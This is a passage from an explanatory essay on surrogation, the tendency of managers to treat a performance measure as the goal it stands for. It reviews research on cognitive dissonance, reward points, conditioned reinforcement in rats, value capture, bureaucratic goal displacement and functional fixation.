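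*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The 1983 study it was modeled on had only ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, far above the average effects of 0.51 and 0.81 found in reviews that pooled many earlier studies.

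In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, believing a university committee would read them. A third group suggested other topics for the committee, which should cause no dissonance. All the students then rated how much they agreed with the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9. Most had also rated it at least a week earlier, when agreement averaged about 1.6.

| What students wrote | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Agreement afterward (1–9) | Change in agreement | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
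|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Arguments for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Suggestions on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but this made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who hadn't followed the instructions, and it didn't vary significantly between laboratories.

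Students who argued for the policy did come to agree with it slightly more than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26). They also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted while writing, as dissonance theory predicts. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse about arguing for the policy agreed with it less afterward. This result doesn't support the theory, though it could be because the strongest opponents found the task most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade.

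A simpler explanation is self-persuasion. People who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing, even if they feel no discomfort. Another possibility is self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. A student might think, "I argued for it, so I can't be all that opposed." Vaidis and colleagues consider self-perception less likely because it gives no reason for the students to feel conflicted.

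### Replies to the replication

Supporters of dissonance theory have questioned whether the test was fair. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were simply told to begin still rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. These students may therefore have felt dissonance too, which would hide the effect of choice. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and other members of the replication team replied that this group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose researchers still interpreted their results as support for the theory.

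*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data using students' reports of how free they felt. Among those who had argued for the policy, only students who reported a lot of freedom moved toward it. This is what the theory predicts, but the students weren't randomly assigned to feel free. As Sleegers and colleagues note, someone who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favor of them and also be less willing to change their mind.

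The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short unrelated task at the start of the session might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so if a small task can make dissonance disappear, dissonance should rarely appear in everyday life. By the same reasoning, dissonance would explain little of the surrogation in offices if it arose only when people had nothing else on their minds.

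Neither side thinks the replication disproves dissonance theory, which has also inspired other kinds of experiment. But the older research on induced compliance is weak evidence for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues examined just over 100 earlier studies and found an average of about 17 people per condition. A study would need 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the earlier studies reached that number, and none had registered its plans in advance.

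### Surrogation without dissonance

The replication weakens the reason for thinking that discomfort caused the lasting bias, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the chess players did. Bentley varied whether players could explain their bets to a boss, not how free they felt, so the design didn't rely on the disputed effect of choice.

It also suggests a different cause. All the chess players explained every bet in writing, including those whose boss would never read the explanations. Players in that group who bet heavily on extra pieces presumably often wrote that extra pieces win games. By the end of the second phase, some may have written several short arguments for trusting the material count and persuaded themselves, much as the students did.

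Repeating the experiment with some players who write nothing would test this. If the bias persists among them, writing isn't the cause. What players wrote for themselves in the second phase would also help distinguish persuasion from gaming. Anyone who admitted to betting on pieces because the boss could see only the material count was gaming.

The students' attitudes also differ from the belief that matters in surrogation. Whether tuition should rise is partly a question of values, and a student can become more favorable to an increase without getting any facts wrong. How often the chess player with more pieces wins is a factual question, and people may find it harder to talk themselves into a false answer to that kind of question, especially if they see the results of their decisions. A manager who judges projects by their survey scores rarely gets such clear feedback, so self-justification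 may be easier in business than in chess.

Even if people justify themselves this way, self-justification can't be the only cause of surrogation. Black and colleagues found that people surrogated on a measure that affected their pay no more than other measures did. Nobody had given them a special reason to act against their beliefs, so they had nothing to justify. Self-justification is better at explaining why pay and evaluation make surrogation worse, and why the problem may continue after a firm abandons a bonus.

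Self-justification might also explain why managers in the 2013 study by Choi and colleagues surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy, but not when they had only discussed it. Someone who chose a strategy has a reason to defend it, and may pay more attention to whether it is working. But this explanation assumes that choosing freely changes people's attitudes, an effect the replication failed to find.

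### Written explanations as a remedy

Letting people explain their work to whoever judges them is one of the few remedies for surrogation with experimental support. Each account of the lasting bias can explain why it worked in the chess experiment. Employees who could explain a risky-looking bet had less reason to distort their betting, so they had less distortion to justify, repeat or carry over into the next phase.

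At the IT help desk described in Strategic Finance, technicians began sending managers short daily reports on their work. A technician who had closed few tickets could explain that a difficult problem had taken most of the shift, and so no longer needed to look for easy tickets. Managers could also learn about work that the ticket count missed. The reports take time to write and read, so the article suggests that firms that can't keep them up permanently should at least use them when introducing a new measure or bonus.

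Explanations helped in the chess experiment even though the boss couldn't verify them. A cynical boss might ignore them, since an employee who had made a foolish bet could invent a good reason for it. Employees apparently expected the boss to take explanations seriously. That expectation might not last in a firm where people have learned to write impressive reports with little substance.

The remedy also requires a boss with some discretion. In the experiment, the boss decided how to divide the bonus and could reward a well-explained bet. If a firm pays a fixed amount for each closed ticket, even an excellent explanation earns the technician nothing, and the technician still has a reason to choose easy tickets.

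In that case, written explanations might even make surrogation worse. A technician who is still chasing the count and has to defend it every day will keep coming up with arguments for it, and the replication suggests that people are somewhat persuaded by arguments they write themselves. The wording of the request may therefore matter. Asking technicians what useful work the count missed that day would turn their attention to the service, while asking them to account for their numbers would invite them to defend the measure.

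## How a measure comes to be valued for itself

Most of the explanations so far involve a mistaken belief, such as too much faith in a survey. Acquired value doesn't require one. A manager can know exactly how unreliable a survey is and still like high scores enough to choose project A over project B.

People often start to want a thing for its own sake after first wanting it as a means to something else. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of money. It is worth only what it buys, but many people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and they can want it this way without being mistaken about what it buys.

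### Working for points

Hsee, Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2003) studied something similar in *Medium Maximization*. They defined a medium as something, such as airline miles, that people earn through effort and exchange for what they want. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes an experiment in which students chose between two short tasks that each earned a gallon of ice cream. One group earned the ice cream directly. The other earned points, and could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio.

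| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Ice cream | Vanilla | Pistachio |
| Points (second group only) | 60 | 100 |
| Share choosing it without points | About three-quarters | About a quarter |
| Share choosing it with points | Less than half | More than half |

Because of the points, many students chose to work longer for a flavor that people generally like less, even though the points didn't change how long each task took or which ice cream it earned.

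In Hsee and colleagues' explanation, quoted in Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Love Reward Points*, people "often fail to fully skip the medium". They try to get a good return in points as well as in ice cream. Even a very weak attraction to the points can change the choice. If a student would pay 20 cents to do the short task for vanilla instead of the long one for pistachio, the long task's 40 extra points reverse that preference once each point feels worth more than half a cent.

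Hsee and colleagues argue that a medium can also make an uncertain reward seem certain, or a shrinking return seem steady. A task that always earns 100 points may seem to offer a certain reward, even if the points only buy a lottery ticket. If every hour of work earns 100 points, the fourth hour seems as worthwhile as the first, even when the prize for 400 points is barely better than the prize for 300.

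The ice cream experiment is good evidence that points can influence people who know what the points will buy, but weaker evidence that the students valued points for themselves. Some may have thought the pistachio was better ice cream because it took more points to get. Others may have compared 100 with 60 because that was easier than comparing a minute's work with a difference in flavor. The students had also known about the points for only a few minutes, so any liking for them must have come from earlier experience of grades, games and money.

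Van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda (2004) found in *Irrelevant Information and Mediated Intertemporal Choice* that loyalty points can affect choices even when people can easily see that the points don't matter. According to Park (2023), in *How Desirable is the Medium*, the study compared programs that gave the same total over three purchases. One gave 200 points each time, and another gave 100, then 200, then 300. The difference in timing was irrelevant, but people seem to have looked only at the points offered for the current purchase. Points influenced them even when they could have chosen by price. Park describes this as a simple process of association that works separately from deliberate thought. If so, people may be drawn to a high number without forming any opinion about what it is worth.

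People can also undervalue a medium. Spiller and Ariely (2020) point out in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...* that a gift card is worth as much as the best thing its owner can buy with it, so adding another shop can't make it worth less. But in two experiments with 2,205 participants, people valued a card less when it could also buy things they found less attractive. They seemed to average the values of its uses, so someone who valued the best use at $10 and another at $6 might value the card at $8.

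This undervaluation grew as the gap between the uses widened, and it didn't appear among people who had first stated which use they preferred. People evidently consider what a medium will buy, though badly. Asking students which ice cream they wanted before mentioning points might therefore weaken the effect Hsee and colleagues found. If students had come to value points for their own sake, asking first should make less difference.

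### How a signal acquires value

Suppose a boss praises a manager whenever the monthly survey score is high. The score means little to the manager at first, but after a few months the manager enjoys seeing a high number even before the boss says anything. Psychologists call a signal that becomes rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer, and Park compares loyalty points to one.

A simple rule describes how this could happen. Let V be the value of the signal, r the reward that follows it, and a the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each new experience counts. After each experience,

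V ← V + a(r − V)

The arrow means the result on the right becomes the new V. The prediction error, r − V, is how much better or worse the outcome was than the person expected from the signal. Suppose V starts at 0, a is 0.5, and the boss's praise is a reward of 1. The boss praises three high scores and then stops.

| High score | Reward (r) | Prediction error (r − V) | New value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
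| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.4375 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.219 | 0.109 |

The value of a high score rises quickly and then levels off, because the manager learns little from praise they already expect. After n rewards in a row, the value is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Once the praise stops, each high score halves the value, so after three such scores, an eighth of it is left.

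The rule explains how people come to like high scores, but it also predicts that they will soon stop liking them once the scores no longer lead to anything good. It doesn't explain why a manager would still care about a survey years after the firm dropped the bonus tied to it.

The reward may not have stopped. If colleagues still congratulate the branch with the best score, the manager has learned correctly that high scores bring something pleasant. Irregular praise could also make the attachment last. After food rewards stop, animals that received them only some of the time usually keep responding for longer than animals that received them every time. This simple rule doesn't predict that difference.

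The manager's own satisfaction might also act as a reward. Suppose that, after the praise ends, each high score still brings satisfaction worth 80% of the score's current value, so that r = 0.8V. The rule then lowers V by only 10% each time, so V takes about seven high scores to halve, instead of one. If the satisfaction were worth the full value, the attachment would never fade. These figures are only an illustration, but this is how a liking that began with a bonus could long outlast it.

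Another limitation of the rule is that it uses the same number, V, for how much reward a signal predicts and how much someone wants the signal itself. Experiments on rats suggest that these are different.

### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking

In a common experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage, and a few seconds later food drops into a nearby tray, whatever the rat does. When the lever appears, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff or gnaw it. Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever means food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever itself as attractive.

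Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that dopamine responds differently in the brains of the two kinds of rat. Many researchers think dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the prediction error. If it does, the burst of dopamine should move from the food to the lever as a rat learns, because the food stops being a surprise. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, describes this shift as robust in sign-trackers and absent in goal-trackers. The goal-trackers' dopamine kept responding to the food even though they had learned that the lever predicted it.

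Drugs that block dopamine also affected the two behaviors differently. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, a later article from Flagel's research group, concludes that rats need dopamine in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, to learn and perform sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. If so, dopamine is essential for making a signal attractive but not for learning what it predicts. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) describes a related experiment in which researchers gave a dopamine blocker to rats that had already been trained. The drug reduced sign-tracking, more so at higher doses, but had essentially no effect on goal-tracking.

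The 2014 article also presents a computer model that reproduces this pattern by combining two ways of learning. One predicts what will happen next, and the other assigns value directly to things such as the lever. Simulated rats become sign-trackers or goal-trackers depending on the weight given to each.

The role of dopamine is probably less clear-cut than Flagel and colleagues first thought. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* (2019) used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a clicking sound to produce goal-tracking, and blocked two types of dopamine receptor separately. Rats needed one type to learn either behavior, but needed the other only to learn sign-tracking. Dopamine therefore seems to contribute to both behaviors, although sign-tracking depends on it more.

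If sign-trackers form a lasting attachment to a signal, they should stay interested in it when the reward loses its appeal. Experimenters can test this by letting rats eat their fill or by making the food seem to cause illness. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that only goal-trackers responded less. Similarly, a manager may keep chasing a score after losing interest in what it stood for.

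*Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) lists three studies that support the finding and one that contests it. The finding is also hard to reconcile with *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience to Reward Cues* (2012), which treats a signal's attraction as its learned value multiplied by the animal's current drive, such as hunger. On that view, the lever should attract a rat much less when it isn't hungry.

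An older experiment shows more clearly that attraction to a signal can keep an animal from getting the reward. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams trained pigeons with a key that lit up before food arrived. They then made any peck at the key cancel the food. Many of the pigeons kept pecking and so lost food they could have had by not pecking.

If people differ as rats do, the same bonus could leave some managers attached to a score and others indifferent to it. The firm-wide average would then hide a large effect on a few people. But sniffing a lever is different from choosing a worse project, and a survey score is a much more complicated signal than a lever. The rat experiments show that learning what a signal predicts and coming to want it can be separate processes, but not how often this happens in offices.

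### The fusion of means and ends

People who enjoy an activity often do it for its own sake, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) explains this by how closely people connect an activity with its goal. Someone who jogs to lose weight sees the jogging and the weight loss as separate. Someone who jogs because it is fun to be outdoors reaches the goal while jogging, and the two may fuse so completely that jogging seems to need no further purpose. Fusion is a matter of degree, so people can do an activity partly for its own sake.

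Kruglanski and colleagues propose four things that promote fusion. A firm that relies on a customer survey could easily supply all of them.

| What promotes fusion | How a firm might supply it |
|---|---|
| The activity and the goal repeatedly occur together | Every meeting about customers starts with the survey score |
| The activity has a unique connection to the goal | The firm has no other measure of satisfaction |
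| The activity and the goal seem similar | The firm calls the score "customer satisfaction" |
| The goal follows soon after the activity | The score goes up within days of a new effort |

The theory would explain why Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures, since no single measure would then be uniquely connected to the strategy. But their result has other explanations. The theory is also about activities, so to apply it to a performance measure, we would have to treat raising the score as the activity.

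In experiments published in 2018, Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found that people who received a bonus for a task right away were more likely to keep doing it after the payments stopped than people who had to wait for the same bonus. This fits the theory well, but it also fits ordinary learning by association, which tends to be stronger when the reward comes quickly.

Rewards can also make people enjoy an activity less. In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. These children later spent less of their free time drawing than children who hadn't expected a reward. Fusion theory can explain this too, because the certificate gave drawing another purpose and so weakened its connection with fun. It is therefore hard to predict whether managers who get a bonus for a high survey score will come to value the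 score for itself or just put up with it for the money.

Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, treat fusion as mostly good for work, because people who see their work as an end in itself find it more interesting and keep at it. Whether it is good for a firm depends on what has fused. A manager who enjoys solving customers' problems will probably serve them well, but one who enjoys watching the score rise may serve them well only when doing so raises the score.

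Fusion could also change either what people want or what they believe. A manager may enjoy raising the score for its own sake while knowing that it isn't satisfaction. Or the score and satisfaction may become so closely linked in the manager's mind that the manager no longer tells them apart, which would be full surrogation.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Value Capture* (2024) that measures can change what people care about. Nguyen describes a relative who went on vacation in Europe with two old friends and had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But the friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also canceled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to make steps so important.

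Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which people with rich and subtle values enter a social setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually as numbers. These simplified versions, such as likes on Twitter, citation counts, school rankings and grade point averages, then come to dominate their decisions.

Nguyen thinks people come to favor clear numbers over vaguer goals because numbers are useful, both in private thought and in public argument. A goal of walking 2,000 more steps settles how to spend an evening in a way that the goal of living well does not. A university department that hires the candidate with the most citations can defend its choice in one sentence, but it has much more explaining to do if it prefers a candidate with fewer citations and deeper ideas.

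Nguyen objects that people who value a measure for itself let others decide what they value. Someone who thinks for themselves about health may discover that sleep matters more to them than exercise and adjust, but someone whose idea of health is a step count has less reason to notice. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack" when they should fit a particular person or community. Nguyen adds that outside institutions usually design these metrics for their own purposes, such as making a large bureaucracy easier to manage (Ohio State University talk notice, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*).

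Value capture can happen without a false belief. John and Shelley may have understood that a step count is a crude guide to health. Besides making people like a high score, value capture can weaken the original value. A manager who comes to care half as much about customers needs only half as much attachment to the score to choose project A.

Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, contrasts the scoring systems of institutions with those of games. People choose to play a board game and can leave it. They may care intensely about points for an hour and then forget them, which is part of the fun. A grade or performance rating stays with people, and they often can't choose other rules. In *Dude, Value Capture*, a newsletter essay about the book, Wilson applies the idea to a philosophy degree, which looks impractical on paper but may have meant more to the student than that suggests.

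### When adopting a score is reasonable

It can be sensible to treat a number as the goal. A person who only intends to get healthier can always find a reason to start tomorrow, but one with a step target can easily tell when they have failed. The target works only if they resist making exceptions. Someone who skips it for one good dinner may skip it for the next, so they might have to cancel a dinner to keep a rule that does far more good than harm over a year.

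Nguyen's argument can survive this objection if people who use a rule remain willing to review it. Suppose a doctor tells John and Shelley that swimming would do more for their health than walking. If they start swimming and ignore the lost steps, the count was a useful tool. If they keep walking to protect their daily totals, they have come to value the count for itself. We can't tell from the story of the vacation which they would do. They might even like walking more than opera and have used the step count as a polite excuse.

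Another objection is that all values come partly from outside. People learn what to care about from parents, friends and teachers, and a number can also lead them to a new interest. A reluctant walker who starts by chasing steps may come to love walking. But Nguyen's complaint is mainly about what happens after people adopt a value. A child who inherits a parent's love of music can develop different tastes, while the owner of a step counter has little say over what counts as a step.

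Large organizations also need common standards. A hospital can't compare its wards if every nurse defines good care differently. Nguyen could accept this and still argue that the nurses needn't adopt the hospital's figures as their own values. But they will find that hard to avoid in a hospital where the figures determine their pay and appear on a screen at the start of every shift.

### Evidence from managers

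Little of this evidence concerns managers or measures of strategy. Hsee and colleagues tested students with ice cream, Spiller and Ariely tested shoppers with gift cards, and Flagel studied rats. Nguyen's examples are more relevant, since grades and citation counts are real performance measures, but they illustrate a philosophical argument rather than test it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies with other aims. Choi and colleagues' participants still favored the measure without a bonus, which either a liking for high scores or a mistaken belief could explain. Bentley's chess players could also have come to like extra pieces for themselves, but they had little time to do so over ten bets.

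Black and colleagues' participants had no time to grow attached to their new measure, but they might already have liked high scores in general, as Hsee's students perhaps did. Most adults were often pleased by good grades during their years of school, so they may like a high score on a new measure the first time they see it.

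## Losing the knowledge of what a measure was for

Suppose the head of an IT help desk starts counting closed tickets to find out which technicians need help. Ten years later, managers use the count to decide promotions, and nobody at the desk can say why it began. Not knowing this, technicians may chase a high count even if they have no special fondness for high numbers and have never had to justify anything to themselves.

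Knowledge of a measure's purpose can disappear in three ways. The people who knew the purpose may forget it or stop thinking about it. They may leave the firm. Or the managers who designed the measure may never have explained its purpose to those who do the work.

### Who knew the purpose, and when

If the cause is forgetting, even the person who designed the ticket count can come to mistake it for what it measures, and the risk should grow the longer people go without talking about its purpose. Someone who has only stopped thinking about the purpose can still state it when asked, and a reminder may be enough to change what they do, but someone who has forgotten it has to learn it again.

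If departures cause surrogation, it should rise after experienced staff leave and be worst in teams with high turnover. Knowledge of a measure's purpose can disappear quickly. Suppose everyone at the help desk knows the purpose, 20% of the staff leave each year, and nobody explains it to their replacements. The share who still know it after t years is 0.8ᵗ, which is about 33% after five years and 11% after ten. Word of mouth slows the loss but doesn't stop it. If each newcomer learns the job from one colleague, and colleagues who know the purpose pass it on half the time, the share falls by 10% a year, and about 35% still know it after ten years.

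If the designers never explained the measure, the people using it would probably mistake it for the thing it measures from their first day, and the problem wouldn't get worse with time. The mistake would probably be most common among those furthest from whoever chose the measure. Measures that a firm gets from outside are likely to cause it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a mining company that receives a high rating from a sustainability agency and believes its strategy has worked, although it has done no lasting good for local communities. The agency presumably knows what its rating leaves out, but the company's managers may not.

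| What happened to the knowledge | Who surrogates | When | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People forgot the purpose or stopped thinking about it | Anyone, including the designer | More as time passes without a mention of it | A reminder |
| People who knew the purpose left | Their successors | After staff turnover | Written records, or a call to a former colleague |
| The designers never explained the purpose | Staff far from the design | From the first day | An explanation |

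A firm can treat a measure as the goal even if nobody who works to it has made the mistake that defines surrogation. For example, a help desk technician whose only instruction is to close as many tickets as possible is following it correctly. The technician never knew what the count was for, so they haven't lost sight of its purpose or confused the count with anything else. But the help desk as a whole still behaves as though the count were good service.

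The purpose of most measures is hard to forget completely. Nobody has to tell a manager that a customer satisfaction survey is about customer satisfaction. People more easily forget the survey's flaws, such as its missing customers who have already left.

But not knowing about those flaws doesn't by itself make people trust a measure too much. Suppose a manager knows that half of all surveys are good, with a correct weight of 0.9, and half are poor, with a correct weight of 0.3, but doesn't know which kind the firm uses. If scores from both kinds are equally spread out, the best weight is the average, 0.6, so the manager will trust a poor survey too much and a good one too little. Managers will trust measures too much in general only if they also tend to assume that a measure is good until they learn otherwise. Lost knowledge doesn't explain that assumption, but attribute substitution might.

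### When rules become ends in themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a classic account of means turning into ends in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). He argues that a large office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it encourages strong feelings about following the rules. To be safe, it encourages stronger feelings than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. Officials then transfer these feelings from the organization's aims to the rules themselves, which Merton calls the displacement of goals. The rules still work in ordinary cases, but they produce bad results in cases the rule-makers didn't foresee.

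Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd's plane over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He had traveled to Antarctica on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, and had stayed at a base called Little America. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had been out of the country and so didn't qualify.

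The officials may have understood the purpose of the residence rule. The bureau's stated reason was that treating Little America as American soil would mean deciding an international question, which it had no authority to do. An official can know what a rule is for and think it absurd in a particular case, but lack the power to make an exception.

Merton's explanation mostly concerns feelings and careers, not knowledge. Officials are promoted by seniority and look forward to a pension, so they have reason to be cautious, and they also come to take pride in their routines. This is closer to acquired value, along with some self-interest. Merton's earlier article *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) does describe groups in which "the original purposes are forgotten" and people follow customary conduct almost obsessively. But the forgetting could as easily result from the change in values as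 cause it, since someone who cares about a rule for its own sake has little need to remember its purpose.

Following a rule to the letter can also be sensible for someone who doesn't know its purpose. Akinyele suggests that auditors can mistake completing the audit program, a list of procedures they have to carry out, for doing a good audit, when the program is only a minimum. This is probably a mistake for an experienced auditor, but a new auditor who doesn't know why a step is on the list can't tell when it is safe to skip, and does better to carry out every step.

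Merton supports the theory with cases and other writers' observations, such as complaints about the manner of clerks at an employment exchange in Greenwich. These make it believable that officials sometimes put rules before purposes, but they can't show how often this happens or whether lost knowledge is the reason.

One of Merton's illustrations, which he took from the critic Kenneth Burke, describes a problem other than forgetting. Chickens that have learned to come for food when they hear a bell will also come when the farmer rings it to gather them for slaughter. They remember what the bell used to mean and respond as if it still meant that.

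### Functional fixation

The human version of this is functional fixation, which psychologists first studied with physical objects. In Karl Duncker's best-known problem, people have to attach a candle to a wall using a few household items, including a box of tacks. They can tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but they find this solution harder to see when the box is full of tacks, because they think of it as a container.

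In 1966, Ijiri, Robert Jaedicke and Kenneth Knight applied the idea to managers, who develop a settled way of turning an accounting figure into a decision.

Suppose half the cost of every product a factory makes is direct cost, such as materials, and the other half is its share of overheads, such as rent. The accountants report the full cost, and the manager sets prices 50% above it, so a product that costs $10 sells for $15. If the accountants switch to reporting only the direct cost, the figure for the same product falls to $5, and the manager should multiply it by 3 to reach the same price. A manager who still multiplies it by 1.5 will charge $7.50 and lose money on every sale.

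Experimenters have often used pricing tasks like this one. Participants set prices for a long series of products, using the reported cost and other information. The experimenter then changes the accounting method and gives them another series. From each person's prices, the experimenter can estimate how much weight they gave to cost:

price = a + b × reported cost + (weights on the other information)

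In the example, b should rise from 1.5 to 3 when the accounting method changes. If b stays near 1.5, the person is fixated. This method lets the experimenter detect fixation without relying on what people say about how they set prices.

Robert Ashton's *Cognitive Changes Induced By Accounting Changes* (1976) reported an influential early experiment on functional fixation. In a later experiment, 190 participants priced three sets of 30 products. They showed functional fixation whether the accounting change came earlier or later. Some received feedback on how much weight they had given each piece of information and what prices those weights implied. Depending on when the change came, the feedback could alter their prices, but it didn't reduce fixation. A second experiment with more rounds had similar results.

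That feedback described what people had been doing but didn't explain what the new figure meant. In *Data Fixation*, Murray addressed this more directly. Murray thought flaws in earlier experiments, including Ashton's, made their results hard to interpret, and so fully disclosed the effect of the accounting change to participants. Those who knew little about the subject and those who knew more both still showed a substantial amount of behavior consistent with fixation.

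Murray's result suggests that people can keep using an old rule even after being fully told that the measure has changed. They may not have worked out how to adjust the rule, which takes some arithmetic even in the simple case above. They may also have had reasons to keep their prices steady. Either way, a memo explaining that a survey has changed may help less than its author expects.

Experimenters could distinguish functional fixation from surrogation by changing a measure's accuracy partway through an experiment. Suppose the correct weight for a firm's survey is 0.6, and the manager uses exactly that. If the firm starts surveying only its happiest customers and the correct weight falls to 0.3, a fixated manager will keep using 0.6 and give the survey too much weight. If the firm instead improves the survey and the correct weight rises to 0.9, the same manager will give it too little.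 A manager who surrogates should give it too much weight in both cases. Most experiments on surrogation would miss this difference because they keep the measure's accuracy constant.

### Choosing a strategy or only discussing it

In the 2013 study by Choi and colleagues, choosing a strategy reduced surrogation but deliberating about it did not. This is relevant to lost knowledge because deliberation is a key part of choosing, so people who deliberate should learn much of what choosers learn about the strategy's purpose. The researchers were surprised that deliberation didn't help, and concluded that involvement in the actual choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation.

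This conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. Failing to find a benefit from deliberation doesn't rule one out, since a small benefit is easy to miss. And the claim that choosing a strategy is necessary can hold only in comparison with deliberating, because other experiments have reduced surrogation without letting anyone choose, for instance by tying pay to several measures.

The result still counts against the idea that managers surrogate mainly because nobody has explained the strategy to them. Bill Tayler, who co-wrote the study, drew a similar lesson with Michael Harris in a 2019 Harvard Business Review article. In the passage that appears in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, they warn that briefings and signs around the building aren't enough, and that firms have to involve people in developing the strategy.

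Knowledge could still be part of the reason, because people remember what they have chosen better than what others have chosen for them. In an experiment published in 2019, Rotem-Turchinski and colleagues showed participants 40 short videos and paused each one in the middle. In one video, the main character asked for a book recommendation. Some participants chose what kind of book to recommend, while others had the choice made automatically. People later recalled more details from the videos in which they had made a choice. Choosers in the 2013 study may likewise have remembered the strategy more clearly when they used the measures.

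Another example in Harris and Tayler's article suggests that knowing what a measure is for helps. According to a summary of the article by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019), they found that physicians who help design a hospital's objectives understand them better, and that this understanding often lets them find the right course of action in spite of a particular metric. This is plausible, but physicians also know a great deal about medicine that no metric captures. A branch manager who knows less about what customers need might get less from the same involvement. Physicians who help design objectives may also feel that the objectives are their own.

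That feeling of ownership is the main alternative explanation. To separate ownership from memory, an experimenter could have pairs of people study the same two strategies, let one person in each pair choose between them, and have both carry out the chosen strategy. Both would have a full written description of it in front of them whenever they made a decision. If the choosers still surrogated less, better memory would probably not be the reason.

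Choosing a strategy oneself has a drawback, however. Panggabean (2015), in *The Balanced Scorecard as a strategy evaluation tool*, asked 66 accountants whether a firm should extend a new strategy after a trial. They based their decision on a balanced scorecard, a report that sets financial results beside other measures, such as customer satisfaction. About half had first selected the strategy from two options. Panggabean made the scorecard results inconclusive, reasoning that someone who considered all of them would decide against extending the strategy.

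An eye tracker recorded where the accountants looked. Those who had selected the strategy tended to go straight to particular measures, while the others were more likely to read the scorecard in order. People who went straight to particular measures were more likely to rate the strategy a success. Participants who received a memo from another manager, who acted as devil's advocate and questioned the assumptions behind the strategy, read more of the scorecard in order.

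The link between selective reading and a favorable verdict is only an association, since an accountant who already liked the strategy might have looked for good news and would have approved it anyway. Selective reading isn't always harmful either. Panggabean cites a 1997 study in which experts who searched selectively made more accurate forecasts. But the experiment gives some reason to think that choosing a strategy can make people less careful about judging whether it worked. They may know that the survey score isn't the same as satisfaction and still pick the scores that suit them.

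Panggabean gives the example of Kodak's managers, who had plenty of knowledge. In 1981 they thoroughly studied how quickly digital photography might spread and identified the factors that mattered, but they then interpreted the results as support for their belief in film.

What people choose may also matter. Akinyele summarizes the 2013 study as showing that managers should help choose the measures, but the managers in the study helped choose the strategy. Choosing a strategy gives people a reason to notice when a measure misrepresents it, while choosing the survey used to measure it may make them more inclined to defend the survey.

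### Measures that managers can revise

Firms can also give managers some control over the measures without changing the strategy. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, Chang, Cheng and Wang found that this flexibility helped in a fast-changing business environment. Their experiment involved decisions about new products, and the flexibility helped when choosing one investment meant giving up the benefits of another.

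The researchers gave UNSW BusinessThink the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers may keep adding gadgets and neglect other kinds of innovation. If customers begin to care more about service after the sale, a flexible system lets managers add a measure of that. The researchers think the main benefit is that managers have to ask whether the feature count still suits the strategy, which requires them to think of the count and the strategy as two different things.

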